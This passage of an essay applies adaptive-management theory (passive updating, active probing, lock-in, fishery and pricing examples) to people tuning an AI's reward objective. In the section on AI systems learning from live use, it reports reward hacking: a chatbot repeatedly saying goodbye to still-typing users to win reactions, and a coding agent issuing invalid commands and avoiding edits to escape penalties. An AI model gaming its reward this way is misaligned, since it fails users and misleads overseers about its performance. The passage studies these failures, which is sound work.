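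The Service's annual reweighting of its four models was single-loop learning. Replacing the models in 2022 and questioning the harvest objective were both double-loop learning, but they called for different evidence. Williams and Brown suggest that managers should look for new models when all the current ones keep predicting the data poorly, and should review the available actions when they never choose one of them. They give no comparable numerical test for a bad objective, which a programme can have even if it predicts the harvest perfectly.

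Williams and Brown define triple-loop learning as reconsidering underlying values and beliefs, while Johnson and Pine define it as reconsidering the governance structure, including who has authority over what. The duck programme has not achieved triple-loop learning by Johnson and Pine's definition, because harvest and habitat programmes still answer to different authorities, and the working groups set up to connect them have not changed that. Johnson and Pine consider most adaptive programmes single-loop at best, and attribute this to how institutions work.

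The company would be engaging in double-loop learning if it decided that refunds are a poor measure of harm. Triple-loop learning, as Johnson and Pine define it, would include asking whether the company alone should decide what counts as harm to its users.

### Measuring what people want from a river

An overseer could try to learn about the world and about values at the same time. The US Geological Survey did this for nearly a decade on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, a species-rich river where the effects of a hydropower dam were uncertain. According to Chapman and colleagues, the programme used its data on both wildlife and local preferences to update a model that recommended how to release the water. Williams and Brown add that the managers surveyed stakeholders about their priorities, and that scientists and professional facilitators worked through a decision model with them in a series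 of workshops.

Here there was separate data on the third unknown. If fish did badly under one pattern of releases, that was evidence about the ecological part of the model, whereas a change in how much people cared about boating was evidence about how much weight the model should give to recreation.

The programme did not settle the main dispute. Chapman and colleagues report that people still disagree over how to provide suitable flows and water temperatures for wildlife while preserving recreation. This may be partly because the model was crude, with only three possible river states and four patterns of release. But a better model would not have removed the conflict, because even after a survey establishes that boaters and conservationists want different flows, somebody must decide how much each group's wishes count.

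The method also carries a risk for an AI's overseer. The releases under study may change people's preferences. A later survey then measures what people want after living with the new flows, which may differ from what they would have wanted otherwise.

### Which disputes an experiment can settle

When people disagree about the consequences of an action, Johnson and Pine advise managers to turn each side's view into a model and let evidence accumulate. For disagreements about how to value the consequences, they say managers need other methods, such as multi-criteria decision analysis, in which people state how much of one aim they would give up for another.

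In 2012 Williams published a method, which Williams and Brown summarise, that appears to break this rule by treating objectives as hypotheses. Managers collect candidate objectives from the people involved, give each a weight, and update the weights with monitoring data, just as they do for models. The data can change the weights on objectives only because the method assumes a probabilistic link between the models and the objectives.

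Suppose an agency is undecided between maximising the duck harvest and protecting the size of the population, and also between additive and compensatory mortality. It judges that protecting the population has an 80% chance of being the right objective if mortality is additive, and a 20% chance if mortality is compensatory. Surveys then raise the probability of additive mortality from 50% to 90%. The probability that protection is the right objective rises from 50% to

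$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

Without the link it would have stayed at 50%. The 90% came from the duck count, but the agency supplied the 80% and the 20%, and no duck count can correct them. The method consistently applies a view about how values should depend on facts, but it cannot test that view, so Johnson and Pine's rule still holds for the true objective.

The rule needs more care when the dispute is about a proxy objective, because people choose a proxy partly for what they expect it to bring about. The claim that harvest is a poor proxy for satisfaction is partly about consequences, so the Service could test it by allowing different bag limits in similar states and surveying hunters in each. If larger bags made no difference to satisfaction or participation, that result would greatly weaken the case for maximising the harvest. The Service could not learn from the same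 experiment how many ducks a given gain in satisfaction is worth.

Before running a trial, an overseer would therefore benefit from separating the parts of an argument about a proxy that the trial can settle from those it can't. Two of the company's engineers might both want to raise the approval weight, but for different reasons. One believes that users who approve of a conversation tend to be better off six months later. The company can test this by trying different weights and following up with users, provided it first defines "better off". The other thinks pleasing users is worthwhile even when it does them no further good. The trial could show how much more a higher weight pleases users and how many more plans fail as a result, but the company would still have to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

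## Passive updating and how it gets stuck

To find out whether users who approve of a conversation end up better off, the company has to try approval weights other than the one it currently thinks best. An overseer who relies on passive updating never does this on purpose. Such an overseer repeatedly chooses the action that would be best if the current estimate were exactly right, then uses the result to update the estimate.

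Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*, because the decision-maker treats an estimate as a certainty. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes it as common practice in companies that set prices by statistical analysis. Its appeal is that the overseer never knowingly accepts a worse result, and nobody has to calculate what information is worth. *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (Walters and Hilborn, 1975) reports that for a salmon stock with only two unknown parameters, even a coarse version of that calculation meant solving the equations about 100 million times for every time step.

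Walters and Hilborn warned in the same paper that an apparently optimal harvest might bring a fishery to a steady state that was not optimal and did not produce the data needed to find the optimum. They thought most fisheries had been lucky because a period of uncontrolled fishing had come first and left records for a wide range of stock sizes.

### Two objections

Walters and Holling later made two objections to passive policies. The first is that such policies tend to confound the effects of management with outside changes, just as the company could not tell whether the price rise or something else had caused its refund requests. If the company changes nothing more, another year of data will not separate the two explanations. Some fisheries have more than 50 years of monitoring, and scientists still argue bitterly about whether fishing or the environment drove their declines. American duck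 regulators had the same problem when they loosened the rules in good years and tightened them in bad ones.

A comparison group would deal with that objection, but not the second. A right model and a wrong model can predict the same results as long as the manager acts on the wrong one. The wrong model then fits the data perfectly, and the manager doesn't notice that a better policy exists.

### A lock-in with two hypotheses

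Suppose an overseer has set the weight on user approval at 0.4 and is considering 0.8. To keep the example simple, assume that the overseer can measure users' welfare on an agreed scale. According to the first hypothesis, a higher weight makes the assistant flatter people and keep quiet about their mistakes. According to the second, it makes the assistant pleasant enough that people listen to its advice. The two predict the following welfare:

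| Weight on approval | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 14 |

The overseer gives the first hypothesis a probability of 70%. The expected welfare at a weight of 0.8 is then

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 14 = 8.4,$$

which is less than 10, so the overseer stays at 0.4. The next reading comes in near 10, as expected. Let $L$ be the probability of that reading, which is the same under both hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the first hypothesis is

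$$\frac{0.7\,L}{0.7\,L + 0.3\,L} = 0.7.$$

The probability would still be 70% after a thousand more readings, because nothing that happens at 0.4 can lower it. The overseer would switch only if it fell below 50%. If the second hypothesis is true, users lose 4 points of welfare in every period, even though the overseer's forecasts keep coming true.

Passive updating corrects excessive optimism about an untried option, but not excessive pessimism. An overseer who gave the first hypothesis 40% would move to 0.8 and soon learn from the results whether that was a mistake.

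Real hypotheses seldom make exactly the same prediction, but learning is almost as hard when their predictions are close. Suppose the second hypothesis predicted 10.1 at the current weight and single readings typically varied by 1 point. If the second hypothesis were true, the overseer would need roughly 170 readings before switching to it, which would take about 14 years at one reading a month.

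Walters and Holling give a similar table for Fraser River sockeye salmon. Keeping the current stock is worth 1 under both hypotheses, while letting the stock grow is worth 0.5 under one and 2 under the other. By one estimate, a larger stock could have been worth as much as half a billion dollars to the fishing industry. They write that the status quo usually wins such disputes because people regard it as proven.

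### When the choice is continuous

The overseer in the example had only two weights to choose from. Harrison and colleagues show that when the range is continuous, passive updating can by itself lead the overseer to the exact point where the hypotheses agree, even though landing there might seem unlikely.

In their model, a seller quotes a price $p$ to one customer after another and knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The chance of a sale is $1.4 - 0.9p$ on the first curve and $0.8 - 0.3p$ on the second. The best price is 0.78 if the first is correct and 1.33 if the second is. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller learns nothing about which is correct from the customer's answer. A seller who thinks the second curve has a two-thirds chance of being correct will charge 1.

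A seller who starts with a lower belief can approach two-thirds but never get past it. If the second curve is correct, the belief is certain to end there. If the first is correct, the probability of ending there is

$$\frac{q_0\,(1-\hat q)}{\hat q\,(1-q_0)},$$

where $q_0$ is the initial belief in the second curve and $\hat q$ is the belief at which learning stops. For a seller who starts at 50%, this comes to one half. Overall, such a seller gets stuck three times out of four. In simulations the seller lost about 27 customers' worth of profit over the first 500 customers, and the loss kept growing in proportion to their number. A variant that charges a different price whenever the belief comes close to two-thirds lost only about four customers' worth over 2,000.

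Passive updating does not always fail, even with two hypotheses. In another of their examples, the demand curves are S-shaped, and the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief passes 54%. The uninformative price, 0.95, lies in that gap, so the seller never charges it and learns the truth very fast. So whether a passive overseer gets stuck can depend on a detail of the problem that the overseer had no reason to examine.

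### How often it settles on a wrong answer

A decision-maker who repeatedly estimates a straight line and uses it to steer an outcome to a target can settle permanently on the wrong action. Lai and Robbins proved in 1982 that this happens with positive probability. When Anderson and Taylor simulated such a decision-maker in 1976, the estimates had appeared to converge to the truth.

In the simplest case analysed in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017), an action $x$ produces the outcome $y = \theta x$ plus noise. The decision-maker estimates $\theta$ from all past data and sets the next action to $x = \hat\theta - 1$. The true $\theta$ is 2.5, so the right action is 1.5. But if the estimate comes close to 1, the action comes close to 0 and the outcome is almost pure noise. The estimate then barely moves, so the next action is also close to 0.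 Of 2,000 simulated runs, 20% converged to an estimate of 1 and stayed there when the runs were extended from 10,000 to 30,000 periods.

A changing world does not always prevent the problem either. When Keskin and Zeevi let the true value rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, 20% of the runs still settled at 1. Estimating from only recent data prevented this, presumably because estimates from less data are noisier, which keeps the actions changing. Walters and Hilborn had similarly proposed giving older catches less weight in fisheries, so that new ones would continue to affect the estimates.

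Pricing with two unknown parameters, the height and the slope of a demand curve, has the same weakness. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) proves that a passive seller misses the best price with positive probability. Den Boer and Zwart point out that their proof covers only the case in which the price sticks at the highest level the seller allows. That case may be very unlikely, and a manager who saw it happen would raise the limit. Their simulations suggested that the price also settles between the limits and is wrong with probability one.

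Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove a result of this kind for a broad class of rules in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*. Their decision-maker knows that outcomes follow $y = \alpha + \beta x$ plus noise, learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by Bayes' rule, and chooses each action as a smooth function of current beliefs. For almost every true $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the estimate of the slope $\beta$ converges to a wrong value with probability one, provided that changing the estimated slope changes the action even when the predicted outcome stays the same.

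One of their examples is a firm choosing how much to spend on advertising. Suppose sales are $10 + 10x$ on average and a campaign of size $x$ costs $x^2/2$. The best campaign has size 10 and earns 60. A firm that believes sales are $26 + 8x$ will choose 8. It expects sales of 90 and gets 90 on average, because $10 + 10 \times 8$ is also 90. It earns 58 and never sees a reason to change.

It is less obvious why a firm that starts with other beliefs should end up in such a position, since every new estimate changes the action a little and so produces some variation to learn from. Let $D_t$ be the gap between the next action and the average of past actions. When the action depends only on the estimated slope, the gap follows approximately

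$$D_{t+1} \approx \left(1 + \frac{k}{V_t}\,\varepsilon_{t+1}\right) D_t,$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the action responds to the estimate, $V_t$ is the precision of the estimate, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is noise. The factor in brackets averages 1, but multiplying by such a factor again and again tends to shrink a number: an increase of 50% followed by a decrease of 50% leaves 75%. A smaller gap means less information, which means a smaller change in the estimate and a smaller gap next time. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gap closes before the firm has gathered enough information to learn the slope.

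The theorem does not give the size of the error, and in the advertising example the firm loses only 2 out of 60. There are also exceptions, such as rules that aim for a fixed target, under which full learning can be likely. Den Boer and Zwart explain that a wrong belief that fits the data still leads to the right action in that case, because the outcome is on target. A seller looking for the highest revenue cannot check the outcome this way, because the seller does not know what the highest revenue is. Similarly, an overseer who wants a refund rate of 5% can see whether the AI has achieved it, but one who wants users to be as well off as possible cannot see how well off they would have been under another weight.

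*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) proves that even an optimal decision-maker, who counts the future benefit of information, generally ends up with a wrong estimate of the slope. This is because learning everything would require giving up more than the knowledge is worth. So an overseer who stops short of the truth has not necessarily made a mistake. The fault in passive updating is that the overseer stops without comparing the benefit of learning more with what they would have to give up to learn it.

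Kaji and colleagues mention AI agents that make a recurring decision on someone's behalf as one case their results cover. Applying the results to an overseer who adjusts an AI's objective goes a step further. It also favors passive updating, because it assumes the overseer can measure what matters and knows the form of the relationship.

### Students against a passive model

Managers who don't use passive updating often rely on experience and judgment instead. Holden and Ellner (2016), in *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources*, compared the two using an online game in which students at Cornell University and Ithaca College ran a simulated fishery. Each student chose a catch every turn, for eight practice turns and then 21 that counted, and scored points for profit. They recorded the random events in every game so that they could later run a model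 through the same game. The model started from the student's practice data, set each catch as if its estimates were correct, and updated those estimates after every turn.

In the first game, with herring, students earned on average 65.4% of what a player who knew the true parameters would have earned. Most did worse than the passive model, even when the researchers gave it the wrong formula for how the stock grows. The second game used salmon, which live through three age classes:

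| Player in the salmon game | Average share of the best possible profit |
|---|---|
| Students | 63.6% |
| Passive model with age classes | 98.4% |
| Passive model that ignores age | 72.3% |

The model that ignored age beat 114 of the 172 students. But its failures were worse than theirs, because in some games it left so few fish that the stock collapsed.

The herring model had the right formula, but it sometimes failed too. It failed when the student had left similar amounts of fish in the water on every practice turn and random variation was high. The model then had little to learn from and usually fished too much. It did well when students had varied their catches, so its success depended partly on experiments the students had run by accident.

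The model did not always need good estimates to make good decisions. After all 21 turns of the herring game, its estimate of the parameter that sets the size of an unfished stock was still off by more than 25% in over 40% of games, yet in many of those games the model earned more than the student. The students were not professional managers and played only for a place on a leaderboard, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts. It is better evidence that passive updating is a strong default when past data are varied but dangerous when they are not.

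### AI systems that learn from live use

Companies now use their users' behaviour to update AI systems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can add to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a model on a million past replies to predict which would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). Each training run took one to two days.

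They trained three versions of the chatbot, differing only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column reflects reward hacking. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. At a weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

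Meta tried three weights at the same time on randomly chosen users, so neither of Walters and Holling's objections applies to its estimate of how the weight affects hearts. The live test doesn't establish how the weight affects users' welfare, because it counted the same reaction that the training had rewarded. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That correlation came from ordinary use and may not hold for a chatbot that has learned to get hearts by saying goodbye.

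Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a much faster loop, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its Tab model and collect the data for the next step. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model should show one only when $p$ is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies about as many accepted suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

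Showing nothing has the same effect here as staying at 0.4 in the two-hypothesis example. If the model wrongly predicts that users will reject a certain kind of suggestion, it shows nothing and gets no evidence that it was wrong. The training method gives some protection by making the model choose partly at random, so it still occasionally shows an unpromising suggestion. But this randomness varies the suggestions, not the objective. Cursor can use acceptances and rejections to teach the model when $p$ exceeds 25%, but not to find out whether 25% is the right threshold.

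Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company can release a new version every five hours, after checking it against standard tests. In live comparisons, code Composer wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

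Composer found two ways to hack the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

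Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get things done, and that every attempted hack is in effect a bug report. This holds only as far as the reward reflects what users want. In the second case it did not, and Composer could have kept editing less and less under that reward. Cursor discovered the problem because it was also tracking how often Composer edited code.

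## Active probing and how the size of an experiment is chosen

An overseer who probes makes the comparison that passive updating leaves out, by counting what an action would teach as part of its value.

### Beliefs as part of the situation

The standard tool for this comparison is dynamic programming, which finds the best action today by first working out the best action at every later date, starting from the end. To include learning, the calculation treats the overseer's beliefs as part of the situation, alongside the physical state of the system. Bond (2008), in *On the Potential Use of Adaptive Control Methods*, sets out a resource manager's problem this way. Adapted to an overseer with two hypotheses, the equation is

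$$V(x, q) = \max_a \Big\{ r(a, x, q) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(x', q') \mid a, x, q\big] \Big\}.$$

- $x$ is the state of the world, such as the size of a fish stock or how far users trust an assistant.
- $q$ is the probability that the overseer gives to the second hypothesis.
- $a$ is the action, such as a weight on user approval.
- $r$ is the result that the overseer expects in the current period.
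- $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is how much a result one period later counts compared with the same result now.
- $x'$ and $q'$ are the state and the belief in the next period. Bayes' rule turns $q$ into $q'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the results that the overseer might see.
- $V$ is the total value of continuing from a given state and belief with the best choices.

The action influences the future through both $x'$ and $q'$. A passive overseer also revises $q$ after each result, but chooses $a$ as if $q'$ would equal $q$, so the value of learning does not affect the choice. Bond defines the value of active experimentation as the difference in value between choosing $a$ with and without accounting for its effect on $q'$.

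That value is sometimes zero. Suppose the company that runs the assistant knows exactly how the approval weight changes refunds, but not how many refunds it would get anyway. The company then learns the same amount about the unknown number whichever weight it picks, so it has no reason to choose one for the information. Other things being equal, Bond expects experiments to be worth most when the effect of the action itself is uncertain.

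The average of $q'$ over the possible results equals $q$, so no trial can be expected to make the more hopeful hypothesis more likely. Walters admits that an earlier formulation by himself and Ray Hilborn got this wrong by treating the estimate as if it were the truth. Its "optimum" was to wait for a favourable estimate and then reduce the uncertainty around it.

### The price and the return of a trial

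In the two-hypothesis example, an approval weight of 0.4 gives users a welfare of 10. A weight of 0.8 gives 6 under the first hypothesis, which has a probability of 70%, and 14 under the second. Suppose one period at 0.8 would reveal which hypothesis is true, that a bad trial does no lasting harm, and that later periods count as much as the present one.

The trial period has an expected welfare of 8.4, so it costs 1.6. Afterwards the overseer keeps 0.8 if the second hypothesis is true and goes back to 0.4 if it is not. Expected welfare in each later period is

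$$0.3 \times 14 + 0.7 \times 10 = 11.2,$$

which is 1.2 more than without the trial. Working backwards from the last period:

- With one period left, the information comes too late to use, and 0.4 is better.
- With two left, the trial yields 8.4 + 11.2 = 19.6, against 20 for staying at 0.4.
- With three left, it yields 30.8 against 30.
- With ten left, it yields 8.4 + 9 × 11.2 = 109.2 against 100.

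The trial is still more likely to lower the total than to raise it, with a 70% chance of ending at 96 and a 30% chance of ending at 140. Over ten periods, it is worth running whenever the second hypothesis has a probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A passive overseer would not try 0.8 until that probability passed 50%.

An overseer who cares little about the future should not run the trial. Even with no end date, the trial is worth running only if the overseer values a result in the next period at more than 57% of the same result now.

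Readings are usually noisy, which lowers the return. Suppose readings at 0.8 vary around the true welfare with a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 12 is about 2.7 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so it raises the probability of the second from 30% to 54%. Expected welfare at 0.8 is then 10.3, which makes 0.8 the better choice.

Any reading above 11.7 justifies the switch. But the first reading falls below that threshold 28% of the time if the second hypothesis is true, and exceeds it 8% of the time if the first hypothesis is true. The next table applies to an overseer who fixes the trial's length in advance and then commits to whichever weight looks better.

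| Periods at 0.8 | Cost of the trial | Gain in each later period | Total over ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 104.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.92 | 104.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.05 | 102.6 |

The third reading costs as much as the first but adds far less. It would be worth taking if the task lasted 100 periods, because the overseer would use the answer for longer. An overseer who decides after each reading whether to take another does at least as well as any row of the table, and the dynamic programme finds the best rule for when to stop.

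### Sockeye salmon in the Fraser River

Walters and Holling's table for Fraser River sockeye has the same form. Keeping the stock at its current size is worth 1, while letting it grow is worth 0.5 if the current size is already the best and 2 if it is not. On these illustrative figures, growth has the higher expected value if the probability that the current size is the best is below two thirds.

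Each entry covers the whole future, so to calculate the entries for the experiment, an analyst has to simulate the noisy data it would produce, the shift in the odds, and the eventual move to the policy that turns out to be right. The 0.5 therefore already allows for abandoning a failed experiment. If the analyst discounts future harvests steeply, the 2 shrinks as well, and the experiment is no longer worth running.

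Walters and Holling describe the Fraser as one of the few cases in which managers took an active approach. In their view, the essential step was that scientists and managers stopped fighting over whose model was right and agreed to lay out the possible outcomes.

A manager who looks only at the worst outcome would still refuse, because 0.5 is less than 1. Walters and Holling find such caution hard to justify in someone who decides for many people with different interests.

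### Ten units instead of one

When there is only one system, an experiment puts all of it at risk. Walters and Holling argue that this risk often outweighs the benefit of experimenting, but that the balance changes drastically when a manager has many similar lakes or populations. In their example, a manager has ten units, and the usual policy yields 1.0 per unit each year. An experimental policy, whose effects last no longer than a year, yields 0.5 if a conservative hypothesis is true and 1.2 if an optimistic one is.

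If $p$ is the probability of the conservative hypothesis, the experimental policy has the higher expected yield when

$$0.5p + 1.2(1 - p) > 1,$$

which means $p < 2/7$, or about 29%. A manager who expected to learn nothing would treat all ten units below that threshold and none above it.

Learning changes the calculation because results from a few units can inform decisions about all ten. At $p = 60\%$, treating one unit lowers the expected yield by 0.22 that year. If the optimistic hypothesis is true and the results show it, treating all ten units will then raise the total yield by 2 every year. A unit's yield varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a single result gives some evidence and the average of four gives much clearer evidence.

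Walters and Holling calculated the best number of units to treat at each value of $p$. When the units vary independently, the manager should treat all ten as long as $p$ is below about 45%, and fewer as $p$ rises above that. When good and bad years affect all the units together, the best number is lower, and the manager should stop experimenting at a lower value of $p$. This is probably because each extra treated unit then provides some of the same information as the others.

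A scientist who wanted the most precise comparison would treat five units every year, whatever $p$ is. The number the manager treats depends on $p$ because the manager also counts the yield lost to the experiment. Walters and Holling suspect that a fuller account of costs would usually favour larger experiments with cruder monitoring over the small, precise ones that ecologists prefer.

### Deployments as units

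Separate deployments of an AI could serve as units, although this extension of the fishery example does not appear in the original paper. If the company runs its assistant for ten client firms, it could raise the approval weight at three and learn something useful for all ten.

The firms are only partly independent units. A news story about AI or a new version of the underlying model could affect all of them at once. If the assistant also keeps training on conversations from all ten, a changed weight at one firm can alter its behaviour at the others, and the company no longer has ten independent units. The effects could also outlast the trial, since users who have learned to distrust the assistant may continue to do so.

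Changing the weight everywhere at once would bring back the problem of the price rise, so Walters suggests deliberately creating contrasts between units.

He also gives a formula for how far one unit should learn from the rest. If the true effect of a policy varies between units with variance $\sigma^2$, and a unit's own estimate of it has variance $s^2$, the weight on the unit's own estimate should be

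$$W = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2},$$

with the remainder on the average across units. If the effect typically differs between firms by 1 point and a firm's own estimate is typically off by 2, then $W = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2$. The company should rely mostly on the average. If the firms differed by 4 points, $W$ would be 0.8, and a trial at three of them would say little about the other seven.

### Why timid experiments seldom pay

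To make an experiment smaller, it is usually better to treat fewer units than to weaken the treatment. From the calculations available in 1990, Walters and Holling concluded that the best choice in any year is either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. Minor experiments reduce yields without speeding up learning much.

Péron, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *A Continuous Time Formulation of Stochastic Dual Control*, study a controller that has to hold a system near zero without knowing whether its input pushes the system up or down. On average, the controller's belief moves towards the truth at a speed proportional to the square of the input, so with half the input it learns a quarter as fast.

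A weaker treatment can reduce welfare more in total because it takes more periods to learn the same amount. Suppose the overseer could also choose an approval weight of 0.6, and that welfare changes along a straight line between 0.4 and 0.8 under each hypothesis. A period at 0.6 lowers expected welfare by 0.8 instead of 1.6. But predicted welfare is now 8 under one hypothesis and 12 under the other, instead of 6 and 14, so it takes four noisy readings to learn as much as from one at 0.8. The total expected loss is 3.2, twice the loss from a single period at 0.8.

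The bargain is better near the top of a smooth curve, where a small move in either direction costs very little. If the cost and the value of the information both grow with the square of the move, $d$, the net gain of a small move is roughly

$$(k - c)\,d^2,$$

where $k$ measures the value of the information and $c$ the cost. If $k$ is smaller than $c$, the manager should not move at all. If it is larger, a bigger move is better until the extra information starts to run out.

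Walters reports this pattern from work with Donald Ludwig on salmon, in which one parameter of the stock was unknown. When uncertainty about the parameter was low, the best policy was to treat the estimate as certain. Above a threshold of uncertainty, the best policy jumped to letting roughly twice as many fish spawn as would be best if the estimate were correct. Small departures from that estimated best number never seemed worthwhile.

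The best probe can be an action that no hypothesis recommends. In another of Walters's examples, a manager chooses among five options for the number of spawners. The third is best under one model and the fourth is best under the other. The fifth is best under neither, but its results would clearly distinguish the two models. For one stock size, the optimal policy was to choose the fifth whenever the probability of the first model was between 25% and 75%.

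### Controlled-variance pricing

Den Boer and Zwart instead recommend a long series of ever smaller deviations. Their method, *controlled-variance pricing*, repairs passive pricing. In each period, the seller estimates demand and works out the price that seems best. The seller charges that price unless it lies too close to the average of all past prices, in which case the seller charges the best price outside a "taboo interval" around the average.

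The interval keeps the variance of the first $t$ prices from falling below $c\,t^{\alpha - 1}$, where the seller chooses $c$ and sets $\alpha$ slightly above one half. With $c = 1$, the price must differ from the average by at least 0.41 after 10 periods, 0.22 after 100 and 0.13 after 1,000. In the simulations, prices could range from 1 to 10.

The seller's total loss over $T$ periods, compared with always charging the best price, grows no faster than

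$$T^{\alpha} + T^{1-\alpha}\log T.$$

The first term comes from the forced deviations and the second from errors in the estimates. A larger $\alpha$ means more probing and better estimates. The two terms balance when $\alpha$ is about one half, and the loss then grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Running the policy for 100 times as long therefore multiplies the loss by a little more than 10, while the loss of a passive seller stuck at a wrong price is multiplied by 100.

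Several differences in the assumptions explain why small deviations work here.

- **The number of decisions.** A seller may set a price every few minutes and can add up thousands of weak signals. A salmon manager may wait years to see the result of one choice.
- **The aim.** Den Boer and Zwart want the price to reach the true optimum eventually, so their seller may never stop learning. The fishery calculations maximise the expected value of the harvest, and a manager can rationally stop while still unsure.
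- **The cost of a deviation.** Revenue in the pricing model has a smooth peak, so a deviation half as large costs about a quarter as much. In the ten-unit example, the manager can only apply the experimental policy in full or not at all.

A smooth peak is not enough by itself, since the salmon model also has one. The theory of long-run losses does not show that small deviations are better than large ones either. Den Boer and Zwart compare their method, controlled-variance pricing, with one by Broder and Rusmevichientong that charges fixed experimental prices in separate learning phases and whose loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. In simulations over 1,000 periods, controlled-variance pricing lost less revenue in five of six sets of problems, partly because the other method did not use data from ordinary periods to estimate demand.

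The same simulations show that the right amount of probing depends on the time available. In one set, where each customer either bought or did not, setting $c = 1$ lost 8.0% of the best possible revenue over 100 periods and $c = 5$ lost 8.4%. Over 1,000 periods, $c = 5$ did better, losing 3.9% compared with 5.0% for $c = 1$.

How large an overseer's experiments should be depends on what it is trying to learn. A company that wants to know how the approval weight affects ratings can learn from thousands of conversations a day, so it can use small, shrinking deviations. If it wants to know whether users are better off six months later, it is closer to the salmon manager. It will get few answers, so each trial should be large enough to give a clear one, provided the company can reverse it.

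### How much probing gains

Walters concludes that deliberate probing should be a basic part of managing renewable resources. The measured gains are more modest than that might suggest. He reproduces 50 simulations of a salmon stock, published by Smith and Walters in 1981, which compare three policies with a manager who knew the true parameters from the start:

| Policy | Average share of the best possible yield |
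|---|---|
| Active | 96.1% |
| Passive | 90.4% |
| No learning | 89.5% |

In most runs the passive policy did about as well as the active one. Probing helped mainly by avoiding the outcome of a few runs in which passive management held the spawning stock at a low level and never produced the data needed to correct the policy. The active policy always achieved at least 80% of the best possible yield.

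Other comparisons give very different figures. In a study of fish stocks that rise and fall in cycles, yields under active and passive policies differed by less than 2%. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, simulated a controller with two inputs, one of which had a very uncertain effect. The passive version made little use of that input and so learned little about it. Two active versions used it more and cut the total cost by 25% and 30%. These results come from a single simulated system, chosen to demonstrate the method.

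The size of the gain depends first on how much a wrong choice costs. For typical Pacific salmon, Walters notes, the average yield stays within 10% of its maximum as long as the number of spawners is within about 30% of the best level. Even perfect knowledge could add little to the yield of a manager who was already in that range. He gives four conditions that must all hold before probing is worth considering:

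- The manager is unsure which action is best.
- The choice of action makes a substantial difference to the results.
- Some actions would teach the manager more than others.
- No single model is already very probable.

Past data also matter, as they did in the students' fishing games. Even with a narrow record, a manager can learn a good deal by passive updating if the action that looks best differs from past practice. Probing is most useful when the action that looks best would only continue a long period of steady management. If the system drifts, old evidence also goes out of date. For salmon, Walters suggests a period of probing about once every 10 to 20 generations.

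An active policy can still fail if all its models are wrong. Walters describes simulations by Smith in which active and passive policies both often failed when the stock was overfished at the start, especially when the simulated population was more complex than the manager's model.

Whether probing is worthwhile also depends on the manager's goal. Walters remarks that maximising the total harvest is about the only goal in resource management for which probing is often optimal. For a manager who is strongly risk-averse or values steady catches, the information is seldom worth the disturbance. An overseer who cares more about avoiding serious harm to a few users than about average welfare should therefore expect to probe less than the two-hypothesis example suggests.

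### When the full calculation is infeasible

The two-hypothesis example needs only one number to describe the overseer's belief. With several unknown parameters, the calculation has to track an estimate of each, the uncertainty in each estimate, and the correlations between their errors. Walters calculates that a simple model of one fish population with three unknown parameters needs ten variables. With only five levels per variable, a computer would have to find the best action at 9,765,625 points for every time step. Computers are far faster now than in 1986, but each further unknown multiplies the number of points.

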